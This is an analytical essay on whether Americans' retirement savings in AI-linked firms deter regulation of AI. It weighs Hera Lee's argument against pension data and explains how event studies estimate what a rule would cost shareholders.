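# Retirement Savings in AI Firms as a Political Constraint on Regulating AI

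## The argument and what it assumes

According to the constraint argument, governments are less willing to regulate AI firms because people's retirement savings are invested in them. The argument mainly concerns the United States, where a small group of AI-linked firms (listed companies whose value depends heavily on demand for AI) makes up a large part of the share indexes that retirement savings track. Supporters think these investments deter legislators from passing safety rules and officials from bringing antitrust cases. Critics answer that most voters own too little stock to care, or care more about other things.

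Suppose a hospital clerk has $80,000 in her retirement plan. Her employer enrolled her when she started work, and because she has never chosen an investment, the plan put her money into a default fund. The fund keeps 60% of its assets in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies. The ten largest, nearly all of them technology firms with a stake in AI, make up roughly 40% of the index, so about $19,200 of her savings is invested in them. A bill then comes before the Senate that would require AI developers to pass safety tests before releasing new models. Investors expect lower profits, and shares in the ten companies fall by 10%. If nothing else moves, the clerk loses $1,920, or 2.4% of her balance. Her senator knows that many thousands of constituents will see a similar loss on their next statement, but won't see there any accidents that the tests prevented. If the senator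 votes against the bill for that reason, or quietly keeps it from reaching a vote, the constraint argument is right about this bill.

The 40% in this example comes from Hera Hyeonseo Lee's *Your 401(k) Is Propping Up the AI Bubble* (2026), the fullest statement of the argument so far.

### How a contribution reaches AI firms

The clerk has a defined-contribution plan, a pension in which the saver bears investment losses. The American 401(k) is the best-known kind. She and her employer pay part of her wages into the plan each month, and her income in retirement depends on what the investments are worth by then.

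Workers once had to sign up for such plans. The Pension Protection Act of 2006 encouraged American employers to enrol them automatically unless they opt out. By 2024, according to Lee, 61% of the plans that the fund company Vanguard administers enrolled workers automatically, and participation in those plans was 94%.

A worker who joins this way has not chosen an investment, so the plan puts their contributions in a default fund. In the US this is usually a target-date fund, named for the year its holders expect to retire. Its managers move money from shares to bonds as that year approaches. In Vanguard's plans, 84% of participants held target-date funds, and 71% of those investors had their whole account in a single one.

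The managers of these funds generally buy shares in the proportions of a cap-weighted index, in which each company's weight is its market value divided by the total for all the companies in the index. If one company is worth $4 trillion and the whole index $50 trillion, 8 cents of every dollar that enters an index fund buys that company's shares. If its share price then doubles while the others stay the same, its weight rises to 8/54, and almost 15 cents of the next dollar buys its shares. Nobody at the fund has to judge whether the higher price makes sense. In this way, by Lee's figures, the ten largest companies went from about 19% of the S&P 500 in 2015 to nearly 41% in 2025, and index fund savers had a growing share of their money in those companies without changing their investments.

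Lee writes that about forty cents of every dollar going into a target-date fund that tracks the S&P 500 reaches these companies. That is right for the part of the fund in the S&P 500 but too high for a fund that also holds bonds, such as the clerk's, where the figure is 24 cents. The share also depends on which companies are counted. Marketplace's *Got a 401(k)?* (2026) puts the seven technology firms known as the Magnificent Seven at a third of the index. A newsletter's estimate for all "AI-related" shares is 48%, which FitzGerald (2026) applies to a typical account in *Do You Know How Much of Your 401(k) Is Riding...*.

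A defined-benefit plan instead promises a set income, usually for life, out of a common pool. Members who die early help to pay for those who live long, as Leatherberry explains of annuities in general in *Social Insecurity*. Losses on the pool fall first on the employer, or on the taxpayer where the employer is a government. A retired teacher with such a pension gets the same cheque the month after a fall in Nvidia's shares. If the shortfall lasts, her state may have to raise contributions or taxes, but that happens years later, through a budget, and is more likely to worry a state treasurer than a member of Congress. Lee's example of a municipal employee in Texas, whose employer enrolled her automatically in 2018, is therefore awkward, because most American public employees have a defined-benefit plan as their main pension.

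Public pension money also reaches AI through private equity and private credit, largely outside the indexes. In *Your Retirement Savings Are Fueling the AI Bubble*, the economist Lenore Palladino (2026) points out that public pension funds have put more and more of their members' savings into these private funds, which data-centre builders have turned to for finance. She cites an estimate by the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform that private equity firms account for 25–30% of data-centre financing. The Trump administration has also opened 401(k) accounts to such funds. Private holdings have no daily market price, so savers would learn of losses late.

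### Lee's case for the constraint

Lee is a doctoral researcher in sociology at Binghamton University. According to ProMarket, an online publication linked to the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, she studies the finance behind cloud computing. ProMarket published her article in May 2026 and again in August, in a summer selection of its most popular pieces.

Most of the debate about AI shares is over whether they are in a bubble. Lee thinks this overlooks whether politicians could let a correction happen if one were due. She doubts they could, because the retirement system has produced "a mass base of involuntary shareholders" who gain when a handful of technology firms grow, whether or not the firms deliver what they have promised. Unlike farmers or gun owners, savers on her account do not have to organise before legislators fear them, because the enrolment rules have already made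 them a group.

She gives three examples of measures that would conflict with this constituency's interests: an antitrust action that breaks up Alphabet, a privacy law that limits the data available for training language models, and labour protections that make it expensive to replace workers with AI. Each would reduce the savings of the workers it is meant to help. The losses would appear immediately on the account statements of millions of households, while the gains (fewer lost jobs, more privacy, weaker monopolies) are abstract and slow to come.

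In the usual account of why regulation fails, a few firms face large costs and fight hard, while the public's gains are spread too thinly for anyone to defend. In Lee's account, the costs are spread thinly too. Regulation is at a disadvantage because people can see the loss but not the gain, so a great deal depends on whether they look.

The argument also depends on the size of the loss. Lee writes that no senator wants to explain a 15% drop in constituents' accounts that followed from the senator's own vote. The ten largest companies would have to lose 37.5% of their value to cause, on their own, a 15% loss in an account held entirely in an S&P 500 fund, and 62.5% to cause the same loss in the clerk's account. A smaller fall in those companies could do so only if other shares fell too. Lee does not estimate how far any of her three rules would move prices.

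From this she draws her most distinctive conclusion, that AI firms are protected without having to spend "a dollar on K Street", the Washington street associated with lobbying, because the bias against enforcement exists before any lobbying begins.

The article then describes a conflict between savers' interests as workers and as investors. Labour's share of income in the American nonfarm business sector has fallen gradually for decades and stood at 54.4% at the end of 2025. People whose wages stagnate rely on investment returns to pay for old age. Lee argues that those who rely on them most are often the clerical and administrative workers whose jobs AI threatens first. To the extent that AI share prices reflect an expectation that firms will save on labour, the value of these workers' retirement savings depends partly on AI replacing workers like them.

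The conflict is real for someone like the clerk, but she has more at stake in her job than in her savings. If she earns $45,000 a year, three weeks without work cost her about $2,600, more than the $1,920 her account lost because of the bill. A saver who did this sum would usually prefer the rule that protected her job. Lee's argument works best for people who do not do the sum, or who have large balances and few working years left.

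Lee adds that the market is slow to correct itself because passive funds own about a quarter of the S&P 500 and take in money every payday, whatever the price of shares. She calls this a partial inhibition, since prices can still fall quickly. Palladino reports that American shares lost $3.2 trillion in a single day in early November 2026. Lee concludes that anyone who wants to regulate AI firms must also change how Americans save for retirement.

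### Two older versions

Fifty years earlier, the management writer Peter Drucker had already argued in *The Unseen Revolution* (1976), republished as *The Pension Fund Revolution* (1996), that pension funds had become the controlling owners of America's large companies. He traced the change to General Motors' pension fund in the early 1950s and called the result "pension fund socialism", because workers now owned the means of production through their pensions. Fifteen years after the first edition, he wrote in *The Governance of Corporations* that institutional investors, chiefly pension funds, held close to 40% of the common stock of the country's large businesses.

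Critics objected to the word "controlling". In *The New Investors*, a review of the book, Bruce-Briggs doubted that workers controlled this capital at all, and in *Pension Fund Socialism*, Migué denied that the change of owners had altered anything fundamental in American capitalism. Drucker conceded part of the point, observing in *The Daily Drucker* that even the largest fund holds too small a share of any one company to control it. These objections do not weaken the constraint argument, which requires savers to be exposed to the firms but not to control them.

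Drucker also wrote, in his chapter on the political lessons of pension fund socialism, that it had so far had "very little impact" on American politics, or even on political rhetoric. This remark is more troublesome for Lee's argument, because it implies that mass ownership through pensions had arrived without visibly changing how the country was governed. A defender of Lee can reply that the typical pension of 1976 was a defined-benefit plan, whose members did not watch their balances fall. That reply is plausible, and it would make the spread of the 401(k) more important to the argument than the spread of share ownership.

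The political half of the idea comes from "The Market as Prison", a 1982 article by the Yale political scientist Charles Lindblom. Farrelly (2007) sets out its reasoning in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*. A government in a market economy cannot order people to invest or hire; it has to induce them. A reform that makes investment less attractive is therefore punished by lost jobs and a sluggish economy, even if nobody organises or intends the punishment. Politicians foresee this and leave the reform alone. Farrelly's example is a party that would like to double the minimum wage overnight but does not dare to.

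Lee's claim about free protection has the same form, but the punishment is a lower account balance instead of unemployment. It comes faster, since share prices react to a bill within minutes, while employers take months or years. It may also be milder, because losing a job hurts immediately, whereas a forty-year-old's fund has decades to recover.

Lindblom's mechanism does not depend on savers. Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* applies it to Tesla's car factory in Brandenburg, one of Germany's poorer states, where the company raised the prospect of around 40,000 jobs. A government in that position has reason to accommodate the company even if none of its voters own shares.

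### Five links

The constraint argument joins five claims, each of which could be false while the others are true:

1. Many voters hold meaningful stakes in AI-linked firms.
2. The proposed rule would lower the value of those stakes.
3. Voters would notice the loss, blame the rule and care.
4. Officials expect this and hold back.
5. Savings, rather than something else, explain the restraint.

Supporters can point to how common share ownership has become. A columnist in Advisor Perspectives writes that the US is now "a nation of stock investors" (*We're All AI Investors Now, and That's Risky*, 2026). Sceptics reply that most voters own little, and that their holdings may be too small to change how they vote.

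The price effect is less certain than Lee suggests. Many rules might barely move share prices, and some could raise them, for instance by imposing costs that established firms can bear and newcomers cannot. The effect also depends on what "slowdown" means, which could be a limit on the pace of AI development or a limit on the building of data centres. Index funds hold both Nvidia, which sells the chips, and the companies that buy them. A building limit would hurt Nvidia, but its effect on the buyers is harder to predict. FitzGerald reports that Alphabet's capital spending reached about $51 billion in a single quarter and pushed its free cash flow to roughly minus $9 billion. Some shareholders might welcome a reason to spend less.

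The argument assumes that savers will notice a loss, blame a regulation for it, and resent it. Sceptics doubt even the first step. According to Palladino, people who protest against data centres often have no idea that their retirement accounts help finance the companies behind them. Lee describes savers who never chose their investments, in funds designed to be left alone, yet she expects them to see a loss at once and resent it. Both can be true if a fall is large enough to make the news, but savers seem likelier to miss a fall of 2 or 3%. Those who do notice must then separate the regulation's effect from everything else that moved the market that month, and mind the loss more than they value the regulation. A CNBC survey that FitzGerald cites found that 52% of voters favoured pausing advanced AI development until Congress passes safety regulations. Many voters presumably own index funds,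 though the figure does not show how those owners answered.

Officials act on what they expect voters to do, and they can be wrong. A legislator who overestimates savers' anger will hold back even if no saver would have noticed, until an election or a rival's success corrects the mistake. Sceptics point to officials who did not hold back. The House of Representatives voted 417 to 3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would only have required state regulators to consider making data centres pay for grid upgrades. The bill failed in the Senate, where it had a majority of 57 to 43 but needed 60 votes, and the Democrats who blocked it wanted stricter terms. Because the bill was mild, these votes are weak evidence of how the same members would vote on a rule that threatened a tenth of Nvidia's value.

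Even if officials do hold back, sceptics can say that they have other reasons. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, maps fifteen ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI. The political ones include society's dependence on AI, the influence of AI companies and geopolitical change, but the paper does not list savers' portfolios separately. Any of these causes could produce the same inaction that Lee attributes to the 401(k), and an observer cannot tell from a stalled bill alone which of them was responsible.

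### A cost or a veto, a rule or a rescue

Supporters make the claim in two strengths. In the weak version, losses in retirement accounts are one cost that officials weigh along with others. In the strong version they amount to a veto, and no rule that would seriously lower AI share prices can pass. Suppose an official backs a rule when

*B* > *K* + *wL*

where *B* is the political gain she expects from the rule, *K* is every other political cost (angry donors, the fear of falling behind China), *L* is the loss to her constituents' retirement accounts, and *w* is the political damage she expects from each dollar of that loss. The weak version says only that *w* is above zero. According to the strong version, *wL* is so large for any serious rule that no realistic *B* can outweigh it.

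Lee makes both a weak and a strong version of the argument. The weak version is that there is a "powerful bias" against antitrust enforcement. The strong version is that retirement finance must change before regulatory correction can become politically viable. Lindblom, in Farrelly's summary, makes only the weak claim that the market "represses (but does not completely stop)" change.

The two versions call for different evidence. A single serious rule that passed even though savers stood to lose heavily from it would refute the strong version. The weak version would survive many such cases, because the prospect of those losses can discourage a government without stopping it. Supporting the weak version requires showing that governments act less often, later or more mildly when savers have more to lose, and by how much. If *w* is barely above zero, the weak version is true but unimportant.

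Concern for savers could make officials slow to regulate AI firms in good times and quick to rescue them in a crash, perhaps with a backstop, which is a government promise to cover losses or guarantee debts if a private borrower cannot pay. Writers often combine these two effects, but they should be considered separately. In the AI Now Institute's *Is the AI Bubble Too Big to Fail*, Amba Kak, who helps to lead the institute, describes the US as "locked into" a future in which all roads lead to big technology companies. The same piece attributes 60% of one year's S&P 500 returns to Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and Broadcom. But an official who votes for a safety rule risks blame for a loss that has not happened yet. In a crash, the loss already appears on savers' statements, and the official gets credit for stopping it. Savers can therefore influence a rescue much more easily than they can influence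 regulation, and a bailout of AI firms would not prove that savers had been holding up regulation beforehand.

A rescue does not rule out strict regulation either. The Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* opposes bailing out the companies and compares the AI boom to the housing bubble of twenty years ago. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), however, Lindblom suggested that a government could offset the severity of its regulation with financial favours to the regulated firms. For example, a government could guarantee an AI company's debts and demand safety tests in return.

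## Working out how much savers have in AI firms

The clerk's exposure was easy to calculate because her fund held only S&P 500 shares and bonds. Most target-date funds also own foreign shares, which adds a step. For a saver in such a fund,

retirement exposure = *e* × *u* × *a*

where *e* is the share of her savings in equities (company shares), *u* is the American share of those equities, and *a* is the share of the American part in AI-linked firms. If 90% of her savings are in equities, 60% of the equities are American and 40% of the American part is in AI-linked firms, her exposure is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 22%. Multiplying by her balance turns this into dollars. Lee's forty cents in the dollar is the answer when *e* and *u* both equal one.

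### Who has an account, and what is in it

The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) is the main source on who owns which assets. It reports the latest round of the Survey of Consumer Finances, which the Fed has run in its modern form every three years since 1989. In 2025, 54.9% of families had a 401(k) or an individual retirement account (IRA), which savers open for themselves. *Americans' retirement savings grow as more families participate in plans* (Revell, 2026) reports that the median balance among those families was $106,000, up 11% since 2022.

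*65.1% of Working-Age Families Have a Retirement Plan, Up From 64.4%* (Beren, 2026) reports a higher figure, using a measure from the same survey that includes defined-benefit pensions and leaves out families whose head is over 64. The lower figure better suits the argument that retirement savings constrain AI regulation, because it covers the accounts in which savers bear the losses themselves. Data from the Investment Company Institute, the fund industry's trade body, give a similar sense of scale. It counts 68.0 million households with mutual funds in tax-deferred accounts, as InvestmentNews reports in *Middle-income Americans riding to retirement readiness with mutual funds, says ICI*.

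Vanguard's *How America Saves* (2026), which covers 4.6 million accounts in workplace plans, is the best source on what the accounts contain. The median balance at the end of 2025 was $44,115 and the average was $167,970. Each balance is with one employer, but a worker who has changed jobs may have several accounts and a family may have two earners, which helps explain why the Federal Reserve's median is so much higher. Vanguard's figures are therefore better for working out percentages than for adding up a family's wealth.

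The median saver in these plans had 89% of the account in equities. The figure was 91% for savers aged 25 to 34, 67% for those aged 55 to 64, and 50% for those 65 or older, many of them retired. Income made almost no difference, because automatic enrolment and target-date funds have given low-paid and well-paid workers nearly the same mix of equities and bonds.

Fund managers differ in how much of the equity portion they invest in the United States. The estimates below assume 60%, roughly the share in a fund that follows the world market. If a manager preferred American companies and held 75%, every figure would be a quarter higher. The estimates set *a* at 40%, the share of the S&P 500 that Lee attributes to its ten largest companies.

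| Age of saver | In equities | Exposure | Stake at the median balance | Stake at the average balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25–34 | 91% | 22% | $4,100 of $18,732 | $11,000 of $50,261 |
| 55–64 | 67% | 16% | $17,200 of $107,269 | $49,000 of $305,006 |
| 65 and over | 50% | 12% | $12,400 of $103,202 | $39,600 of $330,186 |

The average balance represents a high balance here because a few very large accounts raise it to about the 75th percentile of all accounts Vanguard administers.

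The young worker has the largest share of her savings in AI-linked firms but the fewest dollars. If the ten companies fell by 10%, she would lose about $410 at the median balance. Workers her age and their employers together contribute an average of 11.3% of salary, so on a salary of $60,000 her account receives about $565 a month. One month's contributions would more than cover the loss, so her next statement might show no fall. Vanguard makes the general point that new contributions hide some of the damage a falling market does to balances.

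The older worker would lose about $1,700 at the median balance and $4,900 at the average, and she has fewer years to make it up. But her target-date fund has, by design, already moved part of her money into bonds, which reduces her exposure at the age when a loss would matter most.

These figures are much lower than some in the press. FitzGerald imagines a couple near retirement with $720,000 in an S&P 500 fund and calculates that $345,600 of it depends on AI. The arithmetic is right if all their savings are in that fund. If they held the mix typical of their age, with 67% in equities and 60% of those in the US, about $139,000 would depend on AI, counting the same shares as AI shares.

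The clerk's $80,000 balance is unusually large for her pay. The median balance among Vanguard savers who earn between $30,000 and $50,000 is $11,659. If the ten companies fell by 10%, a worker with that balance in the same fund would lose about $280, compared with the clerk's $1,920. Some of these workers have money in other accounts, but probably not enough to make up the difference.

### Which firms to count

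The largest uncertainty is in *a*. Not all of the ten biggest companies are strictly AI-linked, and it is debatable whether Apple's value depends heavily on demand for AI. For the saver aged 55 to 64 with a median balance, the table gives a stake of $17,200. Counting only the Magnificent Seven lowers this to about $14,200, and using the newsletter's 48% raises it to about $20,700, though that wider count probably includes suppliers whose business is only partly AI.

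Two further adjustments pull in opposite directions. Many target-date funds track the whole American market, which includes thousands of smaller companies, so the ten largest weigh somewhat less in them than in the S&P 500. On the other hand, the foreign part of the fund contains AI-linked firms too, such as the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and the Dutch equipment maker ASML. Including them changes the formula to

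retirement exposure = *e* × [*u* × *a* + (1 − *u*) × *f*]

where *f* is the share of the foreign equities in AI-linked firms. If *f* were 10%, the exposure of the saver in the first example would rise from 21.6% to 25.2%.

The same method gives a rough national total. American defined-contribution plans hold more than $14 trillion, according to industry figures cited by Vanguard, and 76% of the money in Vanguard's own plans is in equities. If that share is the same nationally and the other weights are unchanged, these plans have about $2.6 trillion in the ten companies.

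### How unevenly savers own it

Americans hold a larger proportion of their wealth in shares than ever before. Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) put it at 33% at the end of 2025, against about 27% at the peak of the internet boom in 2000. Econbrowser's *Equities Held by Households, 2000 and Now* (2026) estimated 31% in early November 2026, against 26% in 2000. Headline figures of 40% are higher because they measure shares as a proportion of financial assets alone. According to the Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* (2026), households and nonprofit organisations held $205.6 trillion in assets at the end of 2025, of which $143.9 trillion were financial. Houses account for much of the rest.

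Sceptics reply that these dollar totals don't show how many voters own stocks. About 45% of families have neither a 401(k) nor an IRA. About 44% own no stocks, either directly or through a fund, according to Beren's *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025* (2026). The proportion that own stocks fell from 58% to 56% between 2022 and 2025, so wider ownership does not explain the record share of wealth in stocks.

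The median of $106,000 covers only families that have an account. If all American families were ranked by retirement savings, the bottom 45.1% would have nothing. The middle family is only 4.9 percentage points above them, which puts it among the poorest tenth of account holders. About a quarter of Vanguard's accounts hold less than $10,000, so this family probably does as well. At an exposure of 22%, its stake in the ten companies would be below $2,200. If they lost a tenth of their value, the family would lose at most about $220.

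Among families in the lower half who own shares, the median holding is $12,600, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *58% of Americans Own Stocks* (2026), which relies on the 2022 survey. With the same American and AI weights, about $3,000 of that would be in the ten companies.

At the other end, the richest 1% of households own about 51% of equities and funds, according to Beren's *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (2026). Beren draws on the Distributional Financial Accounts, a quarterly Federal Reserve series that divides national wealth among groups of households. Duprey's *The Richest 1% of Americans Own 88 Times More Stock* (2026) compares this group with the poorest half of the country, whose share must then be about 0.6%. Mark's *Americans now have a record 40% of financial assets in stocks* (2026) puts the top tenth's share at 87%. Mark writes for an investment blog, a weaker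 source than the Fed, but the number is plausible because it would leave the households between the top 1% and the top tenth with 36% of the stock, the same as their share of all wealth.

The 87% figure is imperfect evidence for sceptics, though, because it leaves out much of the wealth that the constraint argument is about. The Fed's distributional accounts list 401(k) balances separately, as pension entitlements. Workplace savings are less concentrated than shares held outright, but they are still very unequal. Vanguard groups its accounts into bands by size, and 18% of them contain $250,000 or more. Even if every smaller account were at the top of its band, the smaller accounts together would hold only about a third of the money, so the largest 18% must hold roughly two-thirds or more.

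This inequality also complicates Lee's description of savers as involuntary shareholders, because many savers with large exposure to AI firms chose at least part of it, and those who never chose their exposure mostly have little. Accounts under $10,000 have 89% of their money in target-date funds, as one would expect of people who stayed in the default. Accounts of $250,000 or more have only 37% in target-date funds and 46% in other equity funds, which savers generally have to select.

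### Why age matters

Supporters of the argument can reasonably reply that politicians worry about voters, and that older people vote more and own more. Households aged 55 to 69 hold about half of the money in defined-contribution plans, according to Beren. In the table, the typical saver aged 55 to 64 has four times as much money in the ten companies as the typical saver aged 25 to 34, and the typical saver aged 65 or over has three times as much.

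Wealth outside retirement accounts widens the gap. CBS News reports in *These 18 million households now rank as the richest in the U.S.* that the 18 million households headed by someone aged 75 or older are now the richest age group, and that their net worth rose by 37% in three years. ABC News' *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026) attributes the rise partly to the stock market and reports that the youngest families became poorer over the same period.

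So the middle voter owns more than the middle family in the population, by an amount that depends on turnout. The difference is limited, though, because about 30% of families headed by someone aged 45 to 64 have no retirement plan of any kind, including pensions, and half of Vanguard savers aged 55 to 64 have less than $17,200 in the ten companies if they hold the typical mix. Only the top quarter of older voters have large stakes in Nvidia.

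Those savers may still have influence out of proportion to their numbers, since people with large balances are also more likely to donate to campaigns and call congressional offices. But if they are the ones who deter legislators, the constituency is much smaller than the tens of millions of households Lee describes, and it looks more like the wealthy minority that has always had influence over economic policy.

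### Who pays when a pension fund loses

According to Beren, defined-benefit pensions still cover about one family in four. Their members have no individual account balance, so the calculation has to start from the fund's assets. Suppose a state teachers' fund has $50 billion, with 30% of it in American shares and 40% of those shares in the ten largest companies. The fund then has $6 billion in those ten companies, and if their shares fall by 30%, it loses $1.8 billion.

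Actuaries usually average gains and losses over several years before recalculating what the employer owes, then spread the repayment over a long period. Over twenty years, $1.8 billion comes to $90 million a year before interest. Taxpayers pay most of it through higher taxes or fewer state services. Working teachers may have to contribute more, and future teachers, who had no part in the investment, often join on worse terms.

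A private company covers the cost out of its profits. If the company goes bankrupt, the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation, a federal insurer, pays the pensions up to a legal limit.

### Savers in other countries

The formula also works abroad, with different weights. British employers have had to enrol most workers in a pension automatically since 2012, and the default funds for younger workers typically hold a large proportion of their money in global shares. American companies dominate the world index, so British savers are exposed to them too. If a fund has 80% in equities and 65% of those are American, its exposure to AI firms is 0.8 × 0.65 × 0.4, or about 21%, nearly the same as for a young American.

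Australian employers must now pay 12% of wages into retirement accounts, so almost every employee has one. This answers much of the sceptics' objection about families with no retirement savings. But Australian funds hold much of their money in domestic shares, property and infrastructure. A fund with 30% in foreign equities, 70% of them American, would have only about 8% of its assets in AI firms. Compared with the US, a larger share of Australians own part of these firms through their retirement savings, but the firms make up a smaller share of those savings.

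Dutch workers have traditionally had pensions from large industry-wide funds that promised an income. Losses in these funds reached members sooner than they would in an American public plan, because a fund that fell short could withhold increases for inflation and, in bad cases, cut pensions. The Netherlands is now moving its funds to a system that ties each member's expected pension more closely to investment returns, with reserves to soften the falls. This will make market losses easier for Dutch savers to notice, even if their funds hold the same shares.

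Comparing savers' exposure across countries could help test the argument that retirement savings constrain AI regulation. British savers may be as exposed to Nvidia as American ones, but American senators are not accountable to them, and their own government has much less power over Nvidia's share price. If governments with similarly exposed savers regulate AI very differently, exposure alone cannot explain their policies.

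### What new listings change

The calculations so far include only companies already in the index. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, reached very high valuations as private companies. While a developer is private, someone saving in an index fund owns a piece of it only through listed companies that have invested in it, as Microsoft has in OpenAI, and Amazon and Alphabet have in Anthropic.

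A listing gives savers direct exposure to an AI developer, but less than the headline valuation suggests. Most index providers count only the free float, meaning the shares that outsiders can buy. If a developer lists at a value of $1 trillion and sells a tenth of its shares, only $100 billion counts, which gives it a weight of under 0.2% in an index worth $60 trillion. As founders and early investors sell more of their shares, the weight rises towards 1.6%, and index funds have to buy more.

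If three such developers joined with all their shares in public hands, AI-linked firms' share would rise from 40% ($24 trillion of $60 trillion) to about 43% ($27 trillion of $63 trillion). For the saver with 90% in equities and 60% of those in the US, exposure would rise from 21.6% to 23.1%. Switching from the ten largest companies to the newsletter's wider count makes a bigger difference. This calculation also slightly overstates the increase, because the share prices of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet already reflect their stakes in the developers.

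When savers acquire shares in a newly listed AI company depends on the entry rules of the index their fund tracks. For many years S&P admitted a company to the S&P 500 only after it had traded for twelve months and reported profits, so a large developer that was losing money could be publicly traded but absent from funds tracking that index. Indexes of the whole American market have generally admitted big newcomers within days or weeks. Under rules like these, two similar workers could acquire shares in the same company a year or more apart, depending on which index their employer's default fund tracked. When an index provider shortens the waiting period or drops the profit test, savers acquire the shares sooner, while the price is less settled and insiders still hold most of the stock.

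## Estimating what a rule would take from savers

A saver's exposure is the most she could lose directly if her AI-linked shares became worthless. Her loss from a particular rule also depends on how far the rule lowered their prices. Economists usually estimate that price drop with an event study, which compares a share's actual return around a piece of news with the return investors would otherwise have expected.

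### How an event study works

*Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay, 1997) describes the standard procedure, and the September 2025 ruling on Google's search business is a convenient example. Judge Amit Mehta refused the US Justice Department's request to make Google sell its Chrome browser. *Judge rules Google must share some search data* (Kahn and Oreskovic, 2025) reports that he instead banned exclusive deals that made Google's search engine or its Gemini AI the default on phones, and ordered the company to share some search data with competitors.

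The researcher first finds the day investors could first act on the news. The ruling came on Tuesday 2 September, but Kahn and Oreskovic's article went up at 4:41 pm New York time. The stock exchange closes at four, so the event day is probably Wednesday. When the hour of the news is uncertain, researchers usually measure the return over two days.

They then estimate the return that the share would have had anyway, usually from the market model:

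expected return = α + β × market return

Here β is the percentage by which the share price typically moves when the market moves by 1%, and α is the share's average return on days when the market is flat. Researchers estimate both from earlier data, such as the 120 trading days before the event, and leave out the event itself so that it can't distort the results. If Alphabet, Google's parent company, has an estimated α of zero and β of 1.1, and the market rose by 0.5% on the Wednesday, Alphabet's expected return for that day is 0.55%.

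Alphabet's shares rose 9.1%, according to Wealth Professional's *Billions gained as Google dodges the Chrome sell-off*. Subtracting the expected return leaves an abnormal return of about 8.5%.

Finally, the researcher checks whether the return on the day of the ruling could be ordinary noise. If Alphabet's abnormal returns on other days have a standard deviation of 1.7%, the abnormal return that day is five times as large. Abnormal returns of more than two standard deviations, in either direction, occur by chance on about one day in twenty, so chance is a very poor explanation for a return of five standard deviations.

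Event studies work best over short periods. MacKinlay calculates that a study of 50 firms would detect a true abnormal return of 1% in 94% of cases with daily data, 35% with weekly data and 12% with monthly data. Kothari and Warner (2006), in *Econometrics of Event Studies*, likewise trust results over a few days but warn of serious limitations in studies covering a year or more. An event study can therefore show what investors expected a rule to cost, but not whether they were right.

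### What can go wrong

News often leaks before the official announcement. On a Monday in June 2019, press reports suggested that federal authorities were preparing antitrust investigations of large technology firms. Facebook fell 7.5%, Alphabet 6.1%, Amazon 4.6% and Apple 1%, according to the Associated Press, before the House Judiciary Committee announced its own investigation later that day. A researcher who measured price changes only from the date the agencies filed a case would have missed these falls.

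The same episode shows that a fall in share prices can also reflect other news. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Big Tech Takes a Hit as Antitrust Zeal Spreads to the U.S* puts the four companies' loss at almost $140 billion in one day, but also mentions new trade tensions with Mexico and India. CNN's *Big Tech was the heart of the bull market* (2019) reports that the shares rebounded on the Tuesday, though only Apple's recovered fully.

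Legislation is harder to study than a court ruling, because investors watch a bill for months and adjust prices as its chances change. If they already put the probability of passage at *p*, then

price change on passage = (1 − *p*) × full effect

If investors think a law is 80% likely to pass, and it will cost a firm 10% of its value, the firm's share price falls by only about 2% on the day it passes. The other 8% is lost over the preceding months, when other news is also moving the price. MacKinlay describes a study of merger regulation by Schipper and Thompson, who tried to solve this problem by identifying the dates on which the odds of passage changed. They found mostly insignificant effects, which could mean that the rules cost little or that the dates were too imprecise.

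The market model also assumes that the market return is independent of the event. This error matters especially for AI because the ten largest companies make up 40% of the S&P 500. Suppose a rule lowers the value of all ten by 10% and doesn't affect the rest. The index falls by 4%. If the ten have a β of 1.2, their predicted fall is 4.8%, and the estimated abnormal return is only −5.2%, about half the true effect. The Google example has the same problem to a lesser degree. Alphabet gained $234 billion that day, and Apple, which also benefited from the ruling, gained $130 billion. Together, these gains would lift an index worth $55 trillion by about 0.7%, more than the whole market rise assumed above, so there was little reason to subtract that rise.

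A researcher can use an index that leaves out the affected firms, or compare firms that are more sensitive to AI with firms that are less sensitive, as *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) does around the release dates of major AI models. The second method gives the difference between the two groups. A saver who owns both needs to know the total effect on both groups, which is much harder to estimate. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) say they cannot accurately estimate what a whole national market would have done without the event they study.

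Researchers can become too confident in their estimates when one rule affects many firms on the same day. Fifty chip and software companies that fall together provide much less evidence than fifty independent cases would. Kothari and Warner recommend treating the companies as a single portfolio and comparing its return that day with how much its return normally varies.

### Safety and disclosure rules

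There is no good estimate of what an AI safety law would cost shareholders. The closest for the EU AI Act is *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper that studies stock returns around the announcement of the proposed Act in April 2021. Firms with a deeper presence in the EU and faster AI hiring earned higher returns than others, apparently because experience with European regulators would help them comply. The effect was stronger for firms working on AI that the Act treats as high-risk. This shows that investors expected some firms to cope better than others, but it doesn't measure the Act's total cost to firms, and the data predate ChatGPT.

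No published event study of a US state AI law seems to exist, and one would be hard to do. Governor Newsom vetoed California's safety bill SB 1047 on a Sunday in September 2024, so a study would have to use the Monday as its event day. By then, as Fortune (2024) reports, amendments had clarified that a developer would not face punishment unless its model harmed the public, so investors had less to fear from the bill. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the developers the bill would have affected most, had no listed shares.

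Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, offers indirect evidence. She sorted 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles by the type of AI risk they discussed and measured how each firm's shares responded to unexpected changes in coverage. Coverage of one type, labelled misinformation, peaked mainly when there was news about AI policy, such as the passage of the EU AI Act. The shares that responded most favourably to this coverage earned about half a percentage point more per month than those that responded least favourably, after adjustment for other risks. Shen argues that such news makes policy clearer, which helps firms with large investment plans. If so, some firms gain from clear rules, but her explanation assumes that more coverage means more clarity.

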